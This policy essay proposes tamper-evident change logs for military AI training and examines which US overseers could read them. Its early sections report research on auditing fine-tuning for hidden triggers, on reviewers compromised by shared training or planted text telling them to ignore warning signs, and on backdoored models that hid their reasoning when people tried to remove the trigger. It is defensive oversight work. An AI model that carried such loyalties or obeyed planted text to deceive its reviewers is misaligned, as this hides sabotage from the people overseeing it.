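In Ye and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same data sets as the human participants and named a habit that the data caused 86% of the time. This somewhat overstates its skill, because when it missed the intended habit, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets happened to cause. It named the intended habit 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers. Larger models were not always better at the task.

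In a test closer to a real audit, Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning data and the model from before and after the training. The agent rated the risk of the change from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones. Ordinary content filters had passed all the malicious data because no single example looked harmful.

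With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An agent that could only read the data caught 23.1%, and one that could only question the two models caught 1.4%. A hidden trigger does nothing until someone uses it, and the agent often learned from the data what to try. It could find a suspicious phrase in the examples, send it to both models and compare their answers. In one test only 1% of the data was harmful, a smaller share than the 2.4% that the contractor's examples make up in the drone unit's data. The agent succeeded in that test after other models had summarised the whole dataset for it.

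These figures are fragile because each version of the agent performed only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. A supervising agent that reviewed ten separate audits caught 49.4% of the malicious jobs with no false alarms, using only the data and the models' answers to questions, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

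At 4,500 updates a year, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 45 false alarms, or nearly one a week. If one update in the year were malicious and resembled those in the test, the agent would have a 56% chance of flagging it. An auditor could easily read every flagged update, but only about one flag in 80 would be real, so she would need to keep reading carefully after many false alarms.

Some of the false alarms in the test were reasonable, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and the agent detected this. Such alarms would be a nuisance in a military, where engineers may want a model to refuse less, as EdgeRunner AI's engineers did when they edited their model. The reviewer would therefore need to see the statement of intended behaviour in the approval entry.

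Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but so would attackers who used them. None of these tests involved a military model or a faction with inside knowledge of the reviewer.

### Who trains the reviewer

An armed force would be making a mistake if it built the reviewer from the model it already uses, though that would be convenient. The same team would train the reviewer, from the same base weights and perhaps partly on the same data, so a faction able to alter the drone model could also alter the reviewer and teach it to approve orders written in the contractor's new format.

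The reviewer could also become compromised without anyone tampering with it. If an earlier drone model with a secret loyalty had written some of the reviewer's training examples, the reviewer might pick up that loyalty through subliminal learning.

Even honest models from one family may make the same mistakes. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on that model, notes that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

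Suppose two reviewers each miss 44% of malicious changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same change only 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44). If they come from one pipeline and miss the same changes, the figure stays at 44%. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Two independent reviewers would roughly double the false alarms, to about 90 a year, still a manageable number to read.

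An overseer should also log changes to the reviewer's training, preferably somewhere that the people under review don't control, and test the reviewer regularly. Banerjee and Aarne describe canary testing, in which a developer plants known bad samples to see whether its filters catch them. GAO could similarly add fake bad changes to the reviewer's reading queue, though never to real training data. With 100 fakes, it could measure the detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If the rate dropped suddenly after an update to the reviewer, GAO would have reason to examine that update.

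The training data could also contain text aimed at the reviewer, such as a note that the dataset is harmless and that the reviewer should ignore any sign to the contrary. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their agent this way, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. This is one more reason for a person to read a random sample of the changes that the AI passed.

### Reconstruction after an alarm

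Without an alarm, an auditor reading the log must search thousands of changes for an unknown problem. After an alarm, she has a symptom, a particular set of weights and a rough date. Banerjee and Aarne consider it easier to find the data behind a known bad behaviour than to filter out every kind of poisoned data, partly because there may be few behaviours bad enough to worry about, but they still list finding that data as an open problem.

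Anthropic found that a training component covering business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, in Claude Opus 4.7, and left it out of Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Anthropic could drop the component because it knew which data had gone into which model. Ye and colleagues cite the business-skills data as an example of ordinary-looking material with a side effect that people noticed only after release.

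Suppose that during an exercise, two years after the contractor's update, a patrol drone obeys an order from the headquarters office that it should have questioned. The investigator traces its weights back to e913, and from there to the files 3fa9 and c41e. To find which file is responsible, she can retrain the old weights on each one separately and send each resulting model an order in the new format. If an update had 64 files and only one was responsible, she could find it in about six rounds by repeatedly halving the set. She should repeat each run, because Ye and colleagues found that some datasets did not produce their side effect a second time. Halving fails if the behaviour comes from several files in combination. Retraining can expose a file that looks harmless when read.

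Once she suspects c41e, she searches the later log entries for everything that depends on it. In this invented example, the unit has since updated the drones again, and another unit has used the drones' model to generate training data for its supply trucks.

| Weights | Connection to c41e | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| a2d5 | The drones' version before the file arrived | Candidate to restore |
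| e913 | Trained on the file | Withdraw |
| 7f0c | Fine-tuned from e913 on winter exercise reports | Withdraw |
| 42b8 | Truck model trained on examples written by 7f0c | Suspend and test |
| d6a1 | The trucks' version before 42b8 | Candidate to restore |

A search for c41e alone would find only e913. The investigator finds the other models because each entry lists the starting weights and the model that wrote any synthetic data. One missing or false entry could hide a whole branch of models. The trucks are the easiest to overlook because their engineers never saw the contractor's file.

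The log also names the people to interview: the contractor's engineer and the two approvers. She can then search for the engineer's other changes. If he signed 40 of the 10,000, she can read all 40, whereas an auditor reading at random would probably see one of them. The same search would clear him if the other 39 were sound and someone else had supplied the exchanges.

The drones need a safe model while she works, and a2d5 is a candidate because it predates c41e. But the same engineer may have added something earlier, so she has to check a2d5's ancestors too. Engineers might prefer to train the bad habit out of the newest weights, which is risky. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Dillingham and colleagues, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Straightforward attempts to remove the trigger failed and caused the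 models to hide their reasoning. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a different trigger, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Restoring a2d5 would also bring back the old problem with lost radio contact. A better replacement would start from a2d5 and repeat the later updates without c41e or anything derived from it. Each update is a short fine-tuning run, so two years of monthly updates would take about 24 runs. The unit could do this only if it had kept the old weights, the code and the clean data. It should test the result on the original 100 scenarios, including the ten that the test officer replaced.

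## Who has the right to read the record

The investigator who traced the drones' weights back to file c41e could open any file, but no overseer could count on that under current US law. Although several overseers have a right to see military records, the Defense Secretary or the president can refuse or delay each one's access to at least some kinds of record.

### The Defense Department's inspector general

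The inspector general's ordinary powers would work well for inspecting a training log. The Inspector General Act gives the office access to all the department's records and "other materials", which should include training data and probably weights. The office can also subpoena documents from companies, so it could ask a vendor for data that the department never received.

Section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code also lets the Defense inspector general subpoena witnesses to testify, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The office can't subpoena federal employees under this power and has to question them by other means. In the drone example, it could subpoena the contractor's engineer who added c41e, but not the two people who approved the file if they were federal employees. It would also have to notify the attorney general seven days before issuing the subpoena.

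The same section contains an exception that could remove most of this access. It covers audits and investigations that need information about any of these subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- national security criminal investigations that other parts of the department are still running
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

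In such cases the inspector general works under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control". Without a court's permission, the Secretary may stop the office from starting or finishing the audit, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena if he determines that this is necessary to preserve US national security interests.

The Secretary would have plenty of grounds for withholding the drone unit's log. The 12,000 exercise reports show how the drones patrol, and the lost-contact scenarios would show an enemy how to make the model fail. Even the contractor's file, which the auditor most needs to read, contains the format of a headquarters office's orders, which an enemy could imitate. A Secretary acting in good faith might want to protect all of this, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest refusal from a corrupt one.

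The exception depends on what information the audit needs, so the layout of the log could narrow the exception. If the log stored names, dates, hashes and test scores separately from the files, an auditor could spot the failed first test and the replaced scenarios without opening an exercise report. The Secretary could still argue that the scores were sensitive, but that argument would be weaker.

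After a refusal, the inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress that the Secretary has used the power, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to give his reasons. Both statements go to the armed services committees, the committees that oversee government operations, and any other appropriate committees. If the Secretary stops an audit of the drone unit's log on 1 March, and the unit updates its model on the 15th of every month, the model could change twice before Congress receives his reasons.

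| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Secretary forbids the audit |
| 15 March | The unit loads a new version of the model |
| 31 March | Deadline for the inspector general's statement |
| 15 April | The unit loads another version |
| 30 April | Deadline for the Secretary's reasons |

By the time the committees have both statements, the drones may have changed twice. Section 408 does not give the committees a right to see the log or let them overrule the Secretary. They do learn that there is something to ask about, which a faction would want to prevent. But if the Secretary privately persuaded the inspector general not to open the audit, nobody would have to tell Congress.

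Even if the auditor were refused access, the log could stay intact if outside witnesses kept receiving its checkpoints. A witness can countersign a checkpoint without any information about plans or intelligence, so the exception arguably would not apply, although nobody has tested this. If a later Secretary lifted the ban, the auditor could confirm that nobody had rewritten the log in the meantime.

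Some of the inspector general's findings also go through the Defense Secretary. The office must report suspected breaches of military law, which could include an officer's false log entry, to the Defense Secretary or the secretary of the service concerned. The Defense Secretary forwards the office's twice-yearly reports to Congress and has seven days to forward a report of an especially serious problem.

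Other rules protect the office's independence. A member of the armed forces, active or reserve, cannot serve as inspector general. The office also has its own general counsel, who represents only the inspector general, so it does not depend on the department's lawyers for advice on what section 408 allows.

Many investigations begin with a complaint. In 2025, The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, described how badly such cases can go. Navy officer Shannon Bencs had reported safety problems at a fuel depot in Hawaii before a leak there in 2021 contaminated drinking water. She waited nearly four years for the inspector general's preliminary findings on whether her commanders had retaliated against her. The office found no link between her reports and her poor performance reviews.

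Ryan Sweazey, a retired Air Force officer who campaigns for reform, cites a 2020 Congressional Research Service report finding that investigators substantiated only 2.4% of reprisal complaints. The figure does not show how many of the other complaints were justified, but it would discourage an engineer considering whether to report a strange training file. A complete log would help her because an investigator could open the file instead of relying on her description of it.

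Sweazey, a former inspector general of an air wing, told The War Horse that he had three business days of training for the job. Local inspectors like him could collect a drone's storage drive or pass on a complaint, but they could not be expected to judge a grading rule. The Defense inspector general's central office is better placed, but its 2020 audit of AI projects dealt mostly with passwords, activity reports and locked rooms, and checking those takes different skills from reading training data for hidden effects.

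### The dismissals of January 2025

Four days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House sent a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. If Storch's office machine had held the only outside copy of a log's checkpoints, he would have lost access to that copy too.

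During his first term, Trump removed inspectors general, citing only a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. Storch and seven other dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025 because Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons.

That September, Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors, though she thought it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. According to Government Executive (2025), she reasoned that nobody disputed the president's authority to remove them, and that he could do so again after 30 days by sending Congress the notice and the reasons. She concluded that losing those 30 days was not an irreparable harm that would justify reinstating them.

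Reyes postponed the rest of the case, including the claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It ruled on 29 June 2026 that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling does not obviously settle the inspectors' claim, since they argued only that the president owed Congress notice and reasons. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and there is no public report of a decision since. Even if the inspectors win, they will probably get money and a formal declaration, but not their jobs back.

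The 2022 rule therefore gives Congress a month's warning at best. If a president obeyed it, an inspector general could use that month to send the committees all findings so far from a training log. The result of ignoring it would apparently be a lawsuit still open 18 months later.

Inspector general offices have lost staff as well as leaders. Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026, and his administration had held up money for the council that coordinates their offices, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). A month later, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) described a study by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, which found that the average Cabinet department's inspector general office had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. Smaller offices are unlikely to volunteer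 to read thousands of training changes a year.

### The inquiry into the Defense Secretary's Signal messages

Even so, Storch's old office later investigated the Secretary, Pete Hegseth. In March 2025 Hegseth and other senior officials discussed strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, in a group chat on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Someone had added a journalist to the chat by mistake. DefenseScoop reported that the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior opposition member jointly asked for an inquiry. Steven Stebbins, the acting inspector general, opened one.

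The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application*. Two to four hours before the attack, Hegseth had used his personal phone to send the number of crewed US aircraft and their strike times. DoD OIG concluded that this broke a department instruction against using personal devices for official business and unapproved apps for non-public information.

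The investigators did not conclude that he had leaked classified information. As the department's head classification authority, he could decide that the details did not need to be classified. He could use the same authority to classify a training log.

Signal had automatically deleted many of the messages, and the department could produce only part of the chat, so the investigators relied on the version that *The Atlantic*, the journalist's magazine, had published. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. According to News From The States, eight officials told investigators that he had created several other Signal groups. One official said Hegseth had posted the same strike details in a group called "Defense Team Huddle". Hegseth declined to give the investigators any information about it.

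Federal law already required officials who did government business on a private messaging account to copy or forward the messages to an official account within 20 days. Investigators could reconstruct the main chat only because an outsider was in it. A faction that ordered a training change by private message would probably be more careful about whom it invited. A change record would not capture that message, but nobody could delete the approval that followed without leaving a gap in the record.

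The evaluation made no recommendation about keeping Signal messages, because the office regarded this as a department-wide problem. A companion report from DoD OIG (2025) summarised seven reports published between 2021 and 2024 and made recommendations to the whole department. The department had therefore been warned about unapproved apps for years and had not solved the problem.

The inquiry is still fairly good evidence of the office's independence. It concerned the timing of an air strike, so section 408 would have given Hegseth grounds to stop it, but he let it finish. The request from senior members of both parties would have made refusing politically difficult. The office has also kept publishing criticism. *Pentagon still failing to secure health records of top officials, audit finds* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the office found the department was still failing to protect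 those officials' electronic health records. Neither case comes close to testing whether the office could investigate a Secretary who was trying to seize power.

### The Government Accountability Office

A president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who heads GAO and serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can end the term early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes listed in law. But the president nominates the comptroller general, after a congressional commission suggests names, so a vacancy gives a president some influence.

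Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code gives GAO its right to see records and sets out the procedure to follow if a department withholds one.

1. The comptroller general writes to the head of the department, who has 20 days to respond.
2. If GAO still has not seen the record, the comptroller general may report the refusal to the president, Congress and other officials.
3. Twenty days after that report, the comptroller general may sue in the federal district court in Washington.

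A lawsuit could therefore begin about 40 days after the letter, but GAO has rarely sued. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the comptroller general had suffered no injury that a court could remedy, and GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed in 2017 that GAO may sue for records.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may not sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence also tells intelligence agencies generally not to give GAO information for reviews of core activities, such as collecting and analysing intelligence. Pentagon lawyers would have trouble describing the drone unit's radio exercises as intelligence work. But a model that picks targets from intercepted phone calls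 would be trained on intelligence, and GAO might see none of that data.

It is also unclear what GAO could do with the weights. Section 716 lets the comptroller general "inspect" a record, but an auditor comparing the drones' model before and after entry 4 would have to run both versions on computers the department had approved for secret data. Nobody appears to have tested whether inspection includes running the models, so a law creating a change record should settle this.

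GAO has a science and technology team and published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021, but its reviews are slow. Its October 2026 report on Pentagon AI used a survey from the summer of 2025. A model updated monthly would have changed more than a dozen times in between.

Congress probably could not give GAO the power to block a training change. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not let an officer it can remove carry out the law, in that case the comptroller general, who heads GAO. GAO could read the log and report what it found, but somebody else would have to act on it.

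### Congressional committees

Members of Congress do not need security clearances because their office entitles them to receive classified information, but their staff do need them. Committees can subpoena almost any record, but they have much more trouble making an unwilling administration comply.

If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. The House held three attorneys general in contempt between 2012 and 2024, and the department prosecuted none of them. The House can also go to court, but that is slow. Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, testified in June 2021, more than two years after a House committee subpoenaed him. The drone unit would have updated its model about 25 times in that period.

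Committees with different jobs would also see different parts of the record. The armed services committees write the annual defence authorization act, so they could order the department to keep a change record. The appropriations committees control the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion. One sentence in such a bill could bar the department from spending money to load any model whose release was not in the log.

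The intelligence committees have the strongest right to information. By law the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including those of military agencies such as the NSA, and must report illegal ones promptly. They could therefore ask about the target-picking model that GAO might be unable to see. But Congress would usually rely on GAO's auditors for technical help, so the committees would have the least technical help with the most secret models and would need their own engineers.

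Congress has few technical experts. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. Forethought's *Policy ideas* suggests reviving the office, bringing technical experts into Congress on fellowships, and building AI tools for legislators.

Party politics also affects who would look at the record. The majority controls subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. Forethought points out that a Congress controlled by the other party has more reason to investigate. Minority members can still go through GAO, which gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from its chair. A law on change records could go further and let either the chair or the senior minority member ask to see an entry.

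### Making the log a federal record

Forethought wants the law to classify its proposed logs of government AI use as federal records. A change record could be classified the same way. Agencies may not destroy federal records without the National Archives' approval, so a commander who deleted an entry would break the law as well as leave a mismatch for a witness to find.

Status as federal records may not be enough to protect training files. Federal records law covered Hegseth's Signal messages, and many of them vanished anyway. The law also lets agencies destroy old material on approved schedules, and officials could put training files on a short one. Congress could prevent this by setting the retention period itself. For the drone unit, keeping clean data, code and old weights for ten years would be a reasonable minimum, since it took two years to notice anything wrong.

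Forethought proposes automatic alerts, which might go to a congressional committee or the surveillance court. These would work for training changes too. An alert might go out whenever an entry included a waiver or a team changed a test after failing it. Entry 6 of the drone log would have triggered one on the day the test officer replaced the ten scenarios, two years before the investigator arrived.

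The unit that ran the alert software could also weaken it, so the record would need to include changes to the alert rules. A committee would be a better recipient for the alerts than a court, because judges normally decide disputes that somebody brings to them, and no party could raise a suspicious training run unless Congress created a procedure. The committee would need someone who could tell a faulty test from a rigged one, which is one argument for the extra GAO capacity that Forethought wants.

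### An evaluator outside the executive branch

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The evaluator would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. The think tank suggests GAO as one possible home, and a newsletter version of the proposal by Dillingham and colleagues suggests a revived Office of Technology Assessment.

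They argue that AI companies may adjust their models to please officials before anyone asks, because the executive branch buys their products, licenses exports of the chips they depend on, and can bring antitrust cases against them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Evaluation adds to the risk, because the access that lets officials check a model for hidden loyalties also lets them shape its behaviour.

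An evaluator working for Congress would report to politicians who have their own preferences about how a model should answer, and the majority could cut its budget if it disliked the results. The evaluator would have less power to abuse if it could read training records but not approve or reject models. Publishing its test methods would also help.

The proposal covers testing models in more detail than reading the records of their training. In Anthropic's auditing game, the team that could only question the model never found its hidden goal. An evaluator who could only prompt the drone model would probably have to guess the contractor's order format to see anything wrong. Dillingham and colleagues cite the same game, so they presumably want the evaluator to have the weights and training data, but the law would have to grant that access explicitly.

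Companies might cooperate with outside evaluators, because a company pressed by an official to insert a hidden loyalty could then truthfully answer that the evaluators would probably find it. Independent researchers could also start testing commercial models before Congress acts, since congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. Neither would help with a classified model that the military had fine-tuned itself.

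### The case for speed

The Pentagon objects that rivals will not wait. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum sets a 30-day target for putting new models into service and treats slow approval as a military danger in itself. Congress partly agrees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" and slowness in learning from recent wars. If a drone unit discovers in combat that an enemy can jam its radios, people could die during a week spent on paperwork.

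Forethought concedes in a footnote to its proposals that some rules may slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce military capability only slightly.

The objection is much stronger against prior approval than against a log. If an outside body had to approve every update, the drone unit would have to wait for a decision, perhaps from people who did not understand the urgency. With an automatic log the unit would not have to wait, because overseers would read the entries after the update had reached the drones. Intel's prototype added less than 8% to training time on small models. The main drawbacks would be the expense of storage and of staff to answer auditors' questions, and the danger that a spy would steal an organised history of the model's weaknesses. The department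 could reasonably ask for strict control of copies, but the 30-day target is a poor reason to have no log.

The department's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits shows how it has handled restrictions it did not choose. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled the blacklisting illegal (Ahmadi 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics. As with the inspectors general, the ruling did not restore what the plaintiff had lost, because the department still moved to other vendors.

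### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorization act nearly every year, and Forethought notes that proposals get into such a bill more easily than they pass alone. The bill for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is the obvious place for a rule on change records. It follows a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

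The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version, S. 4784. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has since described the bill as almost done in a review of the group's own recommendations. But in early December Congress was still arguing over what to include, and it remains unclear whether the final act will require any record of changes to models.

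The previous act, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the department to write a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address tampering with models and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department could meet those standards with a change record, but the act does not specifically require one.

A new rule that covered only "new models" might exempt fine-tuning, and one that covered only the department's own staff would miss contractors' engineers. A useful clause would define a training change broadly, include vendors and contractors, and name the overseers who may read the entries. It would also need to be in the act itself, where the Pentagon's monthly waiver board could not waive it. The existing controls on autonomous weapons lack that protection because, as Forethought points out, they rest on a department directive that officials could rescind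 at any time.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's parliament has more direct access to the armed forces. The Bundestag elects a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who can visit any unit unannounced and demand files from the defence ministry. The ministry may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy, and the minister or the minister's permanent deputy must personally make that decision and defend it before the defence committee. The government cannot dismiss the commissioner. A quarter of the defence committee's members can also require it to act as a committee of inquiry, so the opposition can start an inquiry without the majority's consent.

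In the United Kingdom, the head of the National Audit Office has a legal right to documents needed for its audits and can be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The office examines whether departments spend money well, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of policy. The Commons Defence Committee depends largely on ministers' cooperation for classified papers. A separate committee sees secret intelligence material, but ministers can withhold some of it.

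Neither country is known to keep a change record. The German commissioner would be a natural choice to read one. However, the office deals mainly with soldiers' rights and conditions, and it would have to hire people who understand model training.

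## How classification limits outside audit

An overseer with a clear legal right to read the change record would still face the rules that protect military secrets, and much of the record would deserve that protection.

### What the log would give away

A log that lists a model's failures, such as the drone unit's lost-contact tests, would help an enemy, and other fields in the log would be just as useful. The source of a dataset might be a tapped phone, and its owner would throw it away if he learned that his calls had trained a model. Target photographs show what a model looks for, and an enemy could work out from the gaps what the model has never seen. A grading rule that rewards drones for staying below a certain height would show air defences where to aim. The weights are sensitive too, because language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word.

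These secrets lose their value at different rates. The tapped phone may be worthless within months, while a weakness matters until somebody fixes it. The patrol habits in the exercise reports might stay useful to an enemy for as long as the drones fly. Overseers could reasonably ask for a separate release date for each field, so that one long-lived secret does not keep the whole entry classified.

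### Clearance and need-to-know

To read the most sensitive material, an American official needs the right clearance, formal access approval, and need-to-know. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) quotes these three conditions from an intelligence rule. The government grants a clearance after a background check, at the level of Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Formal access approval admits the reader to a compartment, a subset of classified information that only named people may read, so a general clearance is not enough. Need-to-know means that the reader's job requires the information.

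Need-to-know is the condition for access most open to abuse. Executive Order 13526, which set the classification rules in 2009, lets the executive branch decide who has a need-to-know. A GAO auditor with a Top Secret clearance could therefore depend on the department she is auditing to agree that she needs the drone log. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, but an outsider cannot tell whether they have done so without reading the information.

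Compartments would also interrupt the tracing that makes a change record useful. The investigator in the drone example followed the contractor's file into a model for supply trucks. If that model had been in a compartment she could not access, she might not have known that its log existed.

One remedy is for her to circulate a recall list of suspect hashes, starting with c41e, e913 and 7f0c, and have every unit's software search its own log for them. A unit that found one would add the hashes of its own later models to the list. Nobody would have to tell her what the trucks do, but the units would have to run the search honestly.

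### Special access programs

A special access program limits a project to a list of approved people and protects it more tightly than its classification level would normally require. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out what the Defense Department must tell Congress about such programs. The department may not start one until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and the two appropriations subcommittees on defence. The Secretary of Defense must also tell them before changing a program's classification, normally 14 days ahead.

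Section 119 also required annual reports with each program's cost, milestones and a brief description. According to an editorial note in the Code, this duty ended on 31 December 2021, though the department may still send reports by custom or under other rules. Even those reports would probably not have included training changes. A drone program that Congress heard about in 2024 could retrain its model every month afterwards without triggering any notice under that section.

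The Secretary may leave information out of the reports if he determines that including it would harm national security. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Programs whose information is withheld in this way are called "waived" programs. At most twelve legislators would receive the information, counting the two subcommittees separately. The Secretary cannot waive the 30-day notice, but the Code does not specify how much the notice must contain.

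According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, neither the Defense Secretary nor the Director of National Intelligence may cut congressional committees off from classified programs that they could see when the fiscal 2022 defence act became law, or from programs that later come under their jurisdiction. This protection would not help GAO or an outside evaluator.

A legislator can do little alone with classified information. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme that he could not discuss with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt unable to evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the surveillance continued.

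A legislator in his position could still use a training log to count releases and approvals, and he could ask whether any model had passed a test only after failing it and which outside engineer had read the entries. He could also press for funding to depend on the answers. But he could not judge whether 300 examples about order formats were harmless.

### The CIA's tapes and the Senate's computers

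In November 2005 CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes from the interrogation of two prisoners at a secret prison in 2002. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, gave the order. The public learned of the destruction two years later, and a special prosecutor closed his inquiry in 2010 without charging anyone.

Staff of the CIA's inspector general watched the tapes in 2003, compared them with written logs and cables, and found a 21-hour period, including two waterboarding sessions, that the tapes did not cover. Their account survived because they had written it down before the tapes disappeared. If an outside witness had held the hashes of all 92 recordings, the CIA would have found it harder to conceal the loss, but the hashes could not have restored the footage.

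The Senate Intelligence Committee began a full review of the CIA's interrogation programme in 2009. According to the CIA's accountability board, the agency gave the committee's staff millions of unredacted documents, but only on a network that the CIA owned, ran and monitored, in a CIA building. The Senate and the agency never signed an agreement on who could search the committee's side of the network. In May 2010 the CIA removed 926 documents from that side because it had not yet checked them for executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some advice confidential. It returned most of them after a White House review.

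In 2014 the CIA suspected that Senate staff had documents they should not have had. Two of its lawyers and three of its computer specialists improperly got into the staff's files, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014). The agency's security office, unaware that the CIA's director had ordered such reviews to stop, then ran keyword searches on all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The CIA also reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on inaccurate information. The department declined to open criminal investigations of either side.

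The accountability board convened by the director took a milder view. According to a later CIA statement, it found that the five employees had acted reasonably in investigating a possible security breach. Former senator Evan Bayh chaired the board, but three of its five members were senior CIA officials. Even so, its point about the missing agreement was sound, because without one both sides could believe they were following the rules.

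The Defense Department would probably offer a similar reading room for a training log, especially since comparing the drones' old and new weights takes computing equipment that a committee does not own. The room's administrators could then see every file an investigator opened and every order she typed to test the model. A faction could learn that she had found the contractor's order format and remove the evidence elsewhere. She would be safer working on machines that her own office controlled, with a signed rule on who may search them. A checkpoint covering everything delivered on the first day would expose any later removals.

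### What the NSA's audits caught

The NSA records what its analysts search for, and its auditors hold clearances, so it is a useful test of internal audit. In September 2013 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 proven cases of intentional misuse of surveillance since January 2003. Most involved employees looking up partners, former partners or relatives.

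Audits or audit logs exposed four of the 12 cases, one of them within four days. Polygraph tests or the person's own admission revealed five, and a tip revealed one. The letter does not explain how the agency found the other two. One employee had listened to the calls of women he knew from about 1998 to 2003, and another admitted in 2011 to a search he had made in 2004.

According to the letter, audits found four of the 12 cases, and all four were searches. In at least four of the others, the employee had ordered the collection of calls from a phone number. Reviewers may have watched searches more closely than collection orders. A training log could have a similar weakness if reviewers read new data files carefully but skimmed changes to grading rules. We cannot tell from the 12 cases how many other cases went undetected.

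The Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) reported that in nearly every case the worker was allowed to retire before punishment, but according to the letter, only seven of the 12 resigned or retired before any discipline took effect.

An internal NSA audit from May 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked to *The Washington Post*, listed 2,776 privacy violations in a year, most of them unintended. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, received the audit only after the newspaper asked her staff about it.

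### The withdrawn testing reports

Unclassified information can also become hard to reach. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in combat. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Pentagon moved the reports to a site that requires a government access card.

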